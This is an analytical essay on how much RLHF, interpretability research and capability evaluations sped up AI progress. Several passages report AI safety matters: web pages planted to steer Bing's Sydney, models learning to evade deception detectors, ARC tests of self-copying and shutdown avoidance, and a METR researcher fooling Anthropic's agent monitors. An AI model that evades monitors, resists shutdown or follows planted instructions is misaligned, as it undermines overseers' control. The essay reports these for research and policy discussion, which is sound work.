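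In the later footnote, Christiano also estimated how much his own work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI from 2017 to 2020. He guessed "wildly" that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not the top 10, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period. He thought this might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days, which is consistent with his percentage, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. By these estimates, someone can rank among the top 100 contributors and still bring powerful AI forward by less than a week.

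### Would imitation have been enough?

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He pointed to text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two models that OpenAI sold to developers. Only the newer one, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF, and comparisons he had seen suggested real but modest differences between them.

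That comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI seems to have trained the older model to imitate outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, so it had already benefited from human feedback without the reinforcement step. This would make RLHF look less important than it was. OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models, which could distort the comparison in either direction.

InstructGPT is a cleaner test because one team trained both it and an imitation-only version from the same model. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation works "nearly as well". But that rate doesn't measure how much better the answers were, and customers might have paid almost as much for the imitation-only version.

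The critic's main evidence was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which soon became notorious for hostile replies. Gwern, a writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, the critic argued, Sydney was an example of the next-best technology and wasn't a viable product.

Another commenter accepted Gwern's guess but thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA didn't, even though neither had used RLHF. The critic conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation but offered to bet that more imitation training wouldn't fix the problem. Some users also tried to steer Sydney by planting text on web pages it could read, which nobody could do to ChatGPT at the time. Sydney is only one chatbot, and outsiders had to guess how it was trained, so its bad behavior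 is weak evidence about RLHF.

The critic was right about what to measure, though. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst answers at least as much as its average ones. One participant in the discussion suspected that RLHF improves good answers modestly and does more to prevent bad ones. If so, comparisons on ordinary prompts would miss much of the benefit.

If chatbots were unsellable without RLHF, the replacement delay would probably have been shorter, because any lab with a chatbot to sell would have had a strong reason to develop the method. An analyst who combines a large commercial gain with a long delay has to explain why rivals would have ignored that gain. They might have failed to see the opportunity before ChatGPT. The critic recalled that Christiano had once argued that a lack of RLHF probably wasn't holding back commercial use, because otherwise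 more capabilities researchers would have been working on it. But a rival that watched its own version of Sydney fail would have seen the problem quickly.

### Does inevitability make the work neutral?

One commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or, if they wouldn't have, did harm by advancing capabilities.

Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". By the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models would be neutral too, since somebody would eventually have done it for profit. He thought the main effect of most work in science and engineering was to make things happen sooner. If nobody else would have developed RLHF, one would still have to weigh its harms against its benefits.

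He was right on both points. That others would eventually have done the work means only that the replacement delay is finite.

But the argument applies to harms as well as benefits. Christiano says that early RLHF let safety researchers start sooner on the harder problems that come after it. If the team gave those researchers a year's head start, it also gave companies a year's head start on better products. An analyst can't use a long delay to calculate the safety benefit and a short one to calculate the speed-up. The critic made a similar complaint when he recalled people telling him their RLHF work was important because it might not otherwise happen.

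Christiano also argued against his own position by pointing out that much of the work meant to build on RLHF, such as training AI systems through debate, went poorly with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected it to work with models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. This reduces the benefit of having developed RLHF early, but not the amount by which doing so sped up capabilities.

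His other defence was that progress would partly catch up after a delay. Without RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they realised their mistake. He thought such effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. This is a reason to treat RLHF as a one-off gain in capabilities rather than a lasting increase in the pace of progress, though nobody knows how quickly the gain fades.

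### Training methods since ChatGPT

By 2023, RLHF had become the standard way to fine-tune leading language models, according to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*. Researchers were already changing it. Anthropic replaced many of the human comparisons with an AI's judgements based on written principles. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, dropped the reward model and trained the language model directly on human comparisons.

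These alternatives get similar results in several ways, which suggests a shorter replacement delay. But their inventors already knew about RLHF, so we can't infer from these methods how long it would have taken to find a substitute without it.

Reinforcement learning then moved beyond human preferences. In August 2024, Willison (2024) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calling RLHF's reward model "just a vibe check", meaning that it measures what people like and not whether an answer is correct. Karpathy thought nobody had convincingly used "actual RL", with real rewards, to train a language model on open-ended tasks at scale. A month later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method that rewards a model when a program confirms its answer to a mathematics or coding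 question.

This kind of training needs no human preferences, and it improves the problem-solving abilities that Christiano said RLHF mostly did not affect. Accounting for it could raise or lower the estimate for RLHF. If labs would have developed it just as soon without RLHF, then RLHF's direct contribution to today's strongest models is smaller than its role in ChatGPT suggests. But RLHF also gave labs staff and software for running reinforcement learning on large language models. Nobody appears to have estimated how much that experience sped up the reasoning models, but if it brought them forward by even a month, the effect would exceed Christiano's estimate for the whole ChatGPT release.

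In an attributional account, whether RLHF's inventors share the credit or blame for these later methods depends on the analyst's cut-off rule.

### The two accounts side by side

| | Attributional account | Consequential account |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much of the advance from GPT-3 to ChatGPT belongs to RLHF? | How much later would AI have reached a given level if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT by imitation alone? |
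| What the analyst must supply | An allocation rule | How well the imitation version would have done, and when someone would have added RLHF |
| Answer | 1.6% by computing or 59% by preferences, using InstructGPT as a stand-in; at least half in the critic's judgement | Close to zero if Christiano is right; 4 to 8 weeks on the critic's figures, before allowing for replacement |
| What could change the answer | A different rule, or a different list of contributors | Records of rival labs' plans in 2022, or sales of a well-made chatbot without RLHF |

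The 4 to 8 weeks are half of the critic's estimate for ChatGPT, because he gave RLHF at least half of the credit. This treats an attributional share as a consequence, which is valid only if a chatbot without RLHF would have had half the impact. The figure should also account for the replacement delay, meaning how long labs would otherwise have taken to add RLHF. If the extra investment would have built up evenly over two years, and labs would have added RLHF within six months of seeing an imitation-only chatbot misbehave, a quarter of the effect remains, or one to two weeks.

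That is an illustration, but a speed-up of a few days to a few weeks fits the evidence better than either side's original position. InstructGPT clearly outperformed its imitation-only version, which is evidence against a speed-up of zero. A speed-up of several months would require other labs to have ignored an obvious commercial opportunity for a long time.

The attributional account also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. The commenter who posed the dilemma believed that GPT had begun as a safety project, which would have attributed far more of AI's progress to the safety community. Christiano answered that ordinary NLP researchers at Google had invented the transformer, and that Alec Radford had developed OpenAI's pretraining method with no connection to alignment. The commenter checked and agreed.

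Neither column gives the effect of the 2017 research, which began with a separate decision five years before ChatGPT. Someone deciding whether to start a similar project today should ask how soon another group would do the same work and whether the products that need it exist yet.

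## Applying both accounts to interpretability research

RLHF went straight into products, whereas interpretability has mostly affected capabilities by giving people ideas, which are harder to trace. In the best-documented case, a series of papers links a small circuit that Anthropic researchers found inside language models to some of the largest open models of 2026.

### A circuit that continues patterns

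Most language models are Transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention. To predict the next word, each of the model's many attention heads compares the current word with the earlier ones and fetches information from those that match what it is looking for. (Models actually work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a circuit made of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text has mentioned Harry Potter and now reaches "Harry" again. The first head has tagged each word with the word before it, so "Potter" is tagged with "Harry". The second head, called the induction head, finds that tag and makes the model more likely to predict "Potter". The circuit can do this with a name that never appeared in the training data, because it needs only the preceding text.

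The Anthropic researchers argued that these heads play a major part in in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later supported this, at least for artificial patterns. Researchers switched off the induction heads in three models that had learned to predict invented sequences. The two smaller models then did no better than chance, and the largest got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

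### From the circuit to new architectures

Attention is expensive. Reading a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons, and a model that is writing has to keep a record of every earlier token. State space models avoid this by compressing everything so far into a state of fixed size:

new state = A × old state + B × new token

In 2022 state space models needed little compute on long texts but still predicted language less well than Transformers. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used two toy tasks to find out why. In the induction head task, a model reads a string of symbols and has to recall which one came after a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and has to give the number that went with "a". The table shows the percentage of correct answers. S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier state space models, and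 H3 is the design Fu and colleagues built in response.

| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across a text. One part of H3 holds the most recent tokens in order. Another can hold a value for the rest of the text, and multiplying signals lets the layer compare tokens. Fu and colleagues cited the Anthropic paper for the claim that tasks like these account for most in-context learning.

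Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 and described its test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", the branch of interpretability that reverse-engineers circuits. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's performance with 20% less training computation.

Both designs process every token by the same fixed rule. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) let the rule depend on the token, so the model can store a name and ignore an "um". They wrote that they built on intuition from two toy tasks, one of them induction heads. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the induction task on sequences of a million, while no rival model got past twice the training length. As a language model, it matched Transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size.

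### What the acknowledgements prove

An acknowledgement shows that the researchers knew the earlier work and wanted to credit it. In the H3 paper, Fu and colleagues go further than most by explaining how failures on the tasks led to each part of the design. The scores also suggest that they learned something from the induction head task that they didn't learn from the older recall task. A model that scores 78% on associative recall might just need tuning, but 6.8% on the induction head task is barely better than guessing.

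But the same papers also cite other sources. Fu and colleagues took associative recall from a 2016 paper, and others had used versions of it since 2014. They took H3's multiplications from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation attention needs. Mamba's other toy task, selective copying, adapts an old memory test and requires a model to copy scattered symbols while skipping the filler between them. On this task alone, letting the rule depend on the token raised accuracy from 18% to 97%. Gu and Dao also prove that in the simplest case their mechanism reduces to the gates that recurrent networks already had. They could plausibly have reached Mamba without hearing of induction heads. The three acknowledgements aren't independent either, since Tri Dao co-wrote all three papers.

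Fu and colleagues also ran an experiment that allows a rough division of credit. They trained small models with and without two ordinary attention layers and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A standard Transformer scored 20.6.

| | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

The best of these four models is 4.4 points better than the worst. Switching to H3 gains 3.0 points if it happens before the attention layers are added, but only 0.2 if they are already there. The Shapley value averages the two, giving H3 1.6 points, or 36% of the credit, and only part of that should go to induction heads. In a consequential account, H3 gets 0.2 points if engineers would have kept a few attention layers anyway.

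Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, also thought interpretability deserved little credit. Commenting on H3 in 2023, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no capability advance credited to interpretability had reached state-of-the-art models or lasted as models grew. Mamba made him less confident. He called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has capabilities externalities, but still gave interpretability a small Shapley share. He pointed out that studying models on toy tasks was an old idea and that Gu and Dao hadn't used the Anthropic paper's measure of induction.

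Potts takes the opposite side in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He writes that the discovery of induction heads "led to better state space models", naming H3 and Based as examples. He also credits interpretability with a record-setting image classifier from 2013 and with better ways of representing word positions in Transformers, which helped models handle much longer texts. He uses the last example to answer people who expect scale to beat clever design every time, since scaling up the old method wouldn't have been enough.

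Potts counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability. By that definition, interpretability gets some credit for nearly any improvement that began with someone examining a model, but most of those people weren't doing safety research. His evidence better supports a claim about the value of understanding networks than one about the side effects of safety work.

### Did the new models learn the circuit?

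*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) tested several designs on a harder version of associative recall, with 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. Transformers reached 100%, Based 99% and Mamba 91%, while H3 and Hyena failed. H3 had earlier scored 99.8%, but on short sequences with a vocabulary of ten.

They then checked how each model found its answers. They altered the symbol that the model would later have to look up, which spoiled the answer, then restored the model's original internal activity at a single position to see whether the right answer came back. In Transformers and Based, it came back when they restored the activity at the paired value, so these models had stored the pair together, as an induction head does. H3, Hyena and Mamba mostly did the lookup at the end, when the question arrived.

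So H3 and Hyena used a test from interpretability research, but the resulting models didn't learn the mechanism. Potts, who co-authored this work, has a good example in Based and a weaker one in H3. Mamba is harder to judge because it succeeds without induction heads but depends on a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens. Gu and Dao built Mamba's block from H3's, which contains a similar component that Fu and colleagues included to pass the recall tasks. Fu and colleagues may therefore have supplied the part Mamba needed, although short convolutions were already a standard tool.

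### State space layers in the models of 2026

Large models now use these layers, though Chan's doubt about scale was reasonable in early 2023. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mostly from layers of Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, with a few attention layers for passing exact information between tokens. The largest model has 550 billion parameters. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it generates text at five times the rate of other leading open models with similar accuracy, though other parts of the design also contribute to its speed.

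A second line of work leads to Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Mamba-2 lets everything in its memory fade at one rate. In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) combined this fading with the delta rule, which looks up what the memory holds under a given key and then corrects only that entry. They credit the rule to work from 1960 and its use in this kind of model to a 2021 paper, which came out before the induction heads paper. Kimi Delta Attention keeps their structure but lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026).

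*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 layers of this kind and 24 layers of full attention in Kimi K3, and finds that the most common share of full attention in 2026 is about a quarter. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November and kept all 69 layers.

Today's models therefore resemble those in the right-hand column of the perplexity table, where the choice of state space layer made little difference. But that experiment used small models, and the choice may matter more in large ones. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Yang and colleagues' layers with Kimi's in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points.

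*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot credits four changes with making training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's: the new attention, a change in how layers connect, a sparser design, and better training recipes and data. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, that gain equals between ten and eleven months of algorithmic progress. Dividing it equally among the four changes gives the new attention about 11 weeks, and induction heads would get a fraction of that.

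The consequential estimate depends on how much later Moonshot would have had this design if nobody had published on induction heads. If it would have taken three more months, Moonshot's models would have been up to 11 weeks behind where they actually were during those months, and level afterwards. Even three months may be too long, since there were other routes to the same design. All this evidence comes from models whose designs are public. There seems to be no public record of whether the best closed models use such layers, and if they don't, the effect on the frontier has been even smaller.

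### Whether to publish

H3 worried some safety researchers, who debated in 2023 whether to keep publishing interpretability work. One participant argued that most advances in understanding networks can serve either safety or capabilities, but that most of the benefit will go to capabilities because they are easier to improve and more people work on them. This participant wanted researchers to study models' values rather than networks in general.

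Another replied that if capability researchers already have many ways forward, one more may add little, whereas one workable approach to a hard safety problem could help a great deal. A third thought that barriers to publishing would harm a young field more than the occasional capability gain would, and welcomed any capability researcher who switched to interpretability. Chan didn't think researchers should publish everything. So few of these advances last that researchers can learn very little from each case, and one exception could have a very large effect.

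Anthropic was already reviewing its releases case by case. An employee, apparently Chris Olah, who led its interpretability work, said the company considered no research area automatically safe to publish. It weighed the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and had a formal procedure for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to go into detail about what the company regarded as safe, so outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review is. Withholding a result keeps it from Anthropic's rivals but not from its own capability teams.

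Such a review probably would not have stopped the induction heads paper. The paper explained how Transformers work, but the people who used it wanted to replace Transformers, and a reviewer would have needed unusual foresight to predict that.

Withholding the paper probably wouldn't have changed much either, since Fu and colleagues could still have used associative recall. Even so, publishing it could have mattered for safety. With RLHF, the safety benefit and the speed-up had the same replacement delay because one method produced both. Here the two delays can differ. The architects needed only a toy task, and a similar one was already public, while safety researchers who wanted to know how models work needed the circuit itself. The paper may therefore have given safety researchers a longer head start than it gave the architects.

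In a related exchange, one researcher argued that people will rarely make models more capable without trying to. A critic answered that the scientists who studied nuclear fission hadn't been trying to build a weapon.

### Shaping training on purpose

The argument from intentions doesn't apply to research intended to improve training. In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire announced such a programme, which it calls "intentional design". Until then, researchers had mostly used interpretability tools to study models after training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using them during training to control what a model learns from each example.

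Its illustration is a model that trains on arithmetic written in pirate-speak, and so gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. Intentional design would separate the two:

1. Work out how the example would change the model.
2. Break that change into parts and label them. Goodfire does this with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can often name, such as "arithmetic" or "pirate-speak".
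3. Let a person, or a language model following written principles, choose which parts to keep.
4. Train the model so that it learns only those parts.

The last step is the hard one, because if engineers simply delete the pirate part of the change, the model learns it another way. Goodfire reports that other algorithms avoid this, but so far they work on relatively simple behaviours.

Many safety researchers object to using interpretability tools in training, because a model penalised whenever a detector finds deception may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. Goodfire answers with an experiment on hallucinations, or made-up facts. It ran a detector on a frozen copy of the model and used the detector's outputs to reward the model in training. After billions of tokens of training, the detector still worked on the trained model. This is encouraging, but people can check made-up facts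 against other sources, whereas they may have no independent way to tell whether a deception detector still works.

A related objection is that interpretability was supposed to provide a final test of whether a model is safe, but a tool used to train a model can no longer test it independently. Goodfire suggests training with fast tools and testing with slower, more thorough ones. It concedes that such solutions are hypothetical and that the tools' shared assumptions limit how independent the test can be.

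Some researchers also fear that interpretability will help AI systems improve themselves until nobody can control them. Goodfire says it isn't trying to bring this about. That may well be true, but a consequential account also has to include what other companies do with any methods Goodfire publishes.

Goodfire wants models to learn from fewer examples, and expects "a dramatically better return to scale", meaning more improvement from the same computing power. It presents these capability gains as reasons to do the work, so they are better described as co-products of the safety benefits than as side effects. The same method for choosing what a model learns could remove deception or speed up the learning of mathematics. If an attributional account split the work by price, and customers paid mainly for efficient training, most of it would count as capability research, whatever Goodfire's founders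 cared about most.

Intentions don't enter a consequential account directly, but they affect what an analyst should expect. If intentional design were as useful for capabilities as work aimed at capabilities, the 100 safety researchers in the crowding model would speed up progress by 2.9% instead of 0.9%. The replacement delay might be short, though. Goodfire says it drew on several existing techniques, including gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network learn from which data. Other groups that know those techniques could pursue the same idea.

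## Applying both accounts to capability evaluations

Evaluators usually produce tests and scores, not better training methods or network designs. Tests and scores affect the speed of progress only if somebody reads them and acts differently. Those actions could speed up AI development in at least four ways, but they could also slow it down or make AI safer if the results serve as a warning.

| Route | What happens |
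|---|---|
| Training target | Developers train models to do well on the test, and the models become more capable in general |
| Investor signal | High scores persuade investors to spend more on AI |
| Expected pace | Companies treat a published trend as the speed they have to match |
| Copied ideas | Engineers reuse a technique that evaluators developed to run the test |
| Warning | Governments or companies notice a danger sooner and do something about it |

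Code and citations can show that an idea was copied, as they did for induction heads, but there may be no record that a graph led an investor to invest more.

Asking investors what they read wouldn't fully solve this. Suppose an investor puts an extra $100 million into AI after reading ten pieces of evidence, one of which is an evaluation. An equal split makes the evaluators responsible for $10 million. But if the other nine pieces would have persuaded the investor to put in the same amount, the evaluation had no effect on the investment.

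### The time horizon

The best-known capability evaluation is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes half of the four-hour tasks, a third of the eight-hour tasks and two thirds of the two-hour tasks.

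A model's time horizon measures how much human work it can replace. This is often mistaken for how long the model can work by itself, but the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In an explanation published by METR, one of the original paper's main authors admitted to having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but was more confident in the long-run trend because models' horizons span several orders of magnitude.

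When METR published the graph in March 2025, the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised data from early 2026, found that recent models had been doubling it about every three and a half months, which is a tenfold increase each year instead of roughly threefold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff didn't find any of the designs useful.

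### The case against the graph

After looking at who was using the graph, a researcher who had built one of METR's tasks argued in a July 2026 forum essay that it probably increases the risk from AI. The *New York Times* reported that optimists cited the graph as a sign that human-level AI was near, while people worried about safety cited it as a warning. An article in *The Atlantic* used it as evidence against an AI bubble. The venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on", and predicted that agents would reliably do a full day of an expert's work by 2028 and a full year's by 2034.

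Venture capitalists tend to copy each other, so the researcher thought the graph had probably attracted more money to AI. The public had gained little from it, because many people use AI every day and already know roughly what it can do.

The essay also discusses the common comparison between the graph and Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore ran a chip company, and chip makers came to plan around his prediction. Carver Mead, who coined the term, said in 1992 that for people living through it, the law was about "what you're allowed to believe". Moore later called it "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", since companies knew they would fall behind if they went slower. The researcher argued that METR's graph likewise both predicts progress and causes it, even if no lab trains on METR's tasks.

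The researcher did not object to every kind of evaluation. METR also tests how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning, and a lab that competes for a high score on that test will make its models easier to monitor.

Sequoia's post is good evidence that investors use the graph in their arguments, but much weaker evidence that it led them to invest more. A firm that had already decided to back AI agents would naturally illustrate its decision with the most striking graph available. Investors could also base their decisions on companies' revenues, other benchmarks and their own experience with the products. *How to game the METR plot* suspects that the graph has influenced major investments too, but admits to having no first-hand knowledge of boardroom discussions.

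By the earlier conversion from chips to time, the graph would need to increase the stock of AI chips by about 4% to bring capabilities forward by a week. Venture capital increases that stock indirectly, because start-ups that build products on existing models spend much of their money on things other than chips.

Another problem with the comparison to Moore's law is that progress was about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling trend. If companies had treated that trend as the pace to match, progress should have stayed close to it. Companies might still fear falling behind each other, but they could have that fear without METR's graph.

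### Three replies

A METR researcher, answering a similar complaint, described what we would see if the graph's main effect were to speed up AI. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents. Large customers would choose between models by their time horizons. Leaked or published company plans would include targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. The researcher saw none of this, and thought that planning for the next step was much harder with time horizons than it had been with chips.

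The missing customers are the best evidence here, since sales teams would presumably advertise a number that helped them win contracts. The missing plans are weaker evidence because companies keep most of their plans secret. The lack of requests to METR for help is also weak evidence, because labs have their own experts on agents and would have little reason to ask even if they were trying to raise their scores on its evaluations. The list was also meant to detect an effect large enough to outweigh the graph's other effects, so a speed-up of a week or two could happen without any of these signs.

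The METR researcher's other argument is that the baseline differed between AI companies and the public. The companies already believed that AI might soon be able to improve itself and were openly working towards it, while most of the public didn't know this was possible. The companies therefore learned little from the graph, and the public learned a lot. The July essay assumes nearly the opposite about the public. Neither writer offered survey data, though a survey would be a fairly cheap way to find out who is right.

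Someone who works at a leading lab also replied to the complaint, saying that labs do have reasons to care about long tasks, and AI research tasks in particular, but that "the METR benchmark has nothing to do with it". Ordinary users don't know or care about benchmark results when they choose a model.

*How to game the METR plot* shows how easily a lab could have trained for the benchmark. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics were public, and most of the tasks involved cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer could have bought similar tasks to train on, and solving one or two more of the 14 would have raised its model's horizon noticeably. The author doesn't accuse any lab of doing this, and notes that labs have other reasons to train on such tasks.

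This supports the lab employee's account. OpenAI openly targeted these skills for its coding models, and customers pay for coding. If labs would have trained on much the same tasks anyway, the benchmark's effect on training is close to zero. Even a lab that trained to raise its score might have gained little, because narrow training can raise a model's horizon without making it much better at other work. But the employee can speak with authority about only one lab, and the reply doesn't cover investors.

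A commenter on the July essay pointed out that the graph appeared on 19 March 2025, so it can't have affected any model up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, as measured by Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks. METR's data show a smaller acceleration in October 2024. Both accelerations began before the graph was published, so it can't have caused them.

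That settles the matter for models released before the graph, but not for later ones. Moore's law also began as a description of existing chips and later became a target. The commenter added that the trend reflects scaling laws, which relate a model's capabilities to the computing power and data used to train it and "don't depend on anyone's will". That may be true of the laws, but METR plots time horizons against calendar dates, and how quickly a lab moves along a scaling law depends on how much computing power people decide to buy.

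### AutoGPT and ideas copied from tests

An older complaint concerns ARC Evals, as METR was then called. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a "system card", a report on the model's risks that described ARC's tests. Barnes explains in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* that ARC wanted to know whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Her team wrote a little code that turned a language model into something more like an agent, which could run programs. AutoGPT, a popular program released soon afterwards, also ran GPT-4 as an agent, repeatedly prompting it for the next step.

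One forum participant suggested that the system card had inspired AutoGPT, but thought it had made no more than a few weeks' difference because many people were already building similar programs with tools like LangChain. Barnes's description also suggests that the effect was small, since a technique that takes only a small amount of code is easy for others to find.

If the story is true, ARC's tests led to AutoGPT, and ARC could get part of the credit or blame for it under an attributional account. The consequential estimate is tiny. Suppose AutoGPT increased the pace of progress by 2% and arrived three weeks earlier because of the tests. The tests would then have brought capabilities forward by about ten hours under the replacement formula, and 2% is a high estimate for a program that one critic said "does not actually work". AutoGPT also got many people excited about agents, which may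 have mattered more than the code, but that excitement would have come only a few weeks later without ARC.

### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, defended publishing this kind of information in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He wanted evaluators to share their tasks, their results, and detailed descriptions of what AI agents do well and badly. He also wanted them to share details of agent design that might slightly improve on the state of the art, if they couldn't easily separate those details from the results. He accepted that sharing might increase investment in AI, but thought it would still significantly reduce the risks.

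He gave two reasons and said either would be enough. The first was that understanding what AI can do is valuable in itself. The second was that speeding up language model agents was, he thought, roughly neutral and perhaps good. He considered these agents a safer way to build powerful AI than the alternatives because they solved problems in steps that people could read.

A critic accepted the first reason but not the second. He expected companies to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make the agents hard to check. Christiano guessed that such training would make only a marginal difference, probably smaller than RLHF's. The critic was closer to the truth, given how much reinforcement learning has improved reasoning models since o1. But models still do their hardest thinking in readable steps. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the best internal models at Anthropic,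 Google, Meta and OpenAI can't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which makes it likely that monitoring will work. Christiano's second reason looks weaker than it did in 2023, though parts of it have held up well.

Another commenter applied a consequential test to ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT that somebody had told to destroy humanity. Under this test, evaluators did no harm by trying something similar first under controlled conditions if other people were going to build it soon anyway. The benefit was less clear if the evaluators built a better version than anyone else would have tried, or built one much sooner. The commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance what other people will try.

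Sharing could also affect how recklessly companies race. In one mathematical model of an AI race, the effect of openness depends on how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much each extra unit of investment in capabilities improves a developer's chance of winning. When winning depends mostly on luck, it doesn't matter whether developers can see each other's capabilities, because nobody gains by cutting corners on safety. As the race becomes more decisive, secrecy is at first more dangerous than openness, and openness becomes more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive. Christiano could be wrong about sharing for this reason, but his critics would need to show that AI companies are in a highly decisive race.

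### Evaluations as warnings

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments, and several governments agreed that their AI safety institutes would share information about evaluations. Many commitments of this type take the form "if a model can do X, then we will do Y", so they depend on tests of whether the model can do X. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, warned that capability evaluations weren't on track to provide this, and offered grants to improve them. One of its teams had earlier asked 47 senior people in the field whether funding such work would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were on the positive side. Their answers show what people in AI safety believed, but they had no better data on the graph's effects than anyone else.

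METR's *Progress Report* describes a more direct kind of warning. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes, so a model that writes down its reasoning would find this much harder. METR can give a company these details privately, so the company can fix its monitors without rivals or investors learning anything that would speed them up.

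Decisions made because of the time horizon graph are harder to find. The Seoul commitments came almost a year before it. The July essay mentions a policy group that cited the graph while calling for safeguards, but that citation is the same kind of evidence as Sequoia's investment post, so METR's defenders can't count it as a benefit unless they also count the post as a harm.

A possible case is METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay 25 days later. If METR's findings persuaded Anthropic to delay training, they delayed dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, by Lifland's estimate. There is no public evidence that the findings persuaded Anthropic, which already had its own internal data.

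### Perplexity as a speed limit

Later that month, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist published the perplexity of OpenAI's models after pretraining and proposed using such measurements to slow AI down (Pachocki, 2026). A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a better predictor scores lower. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

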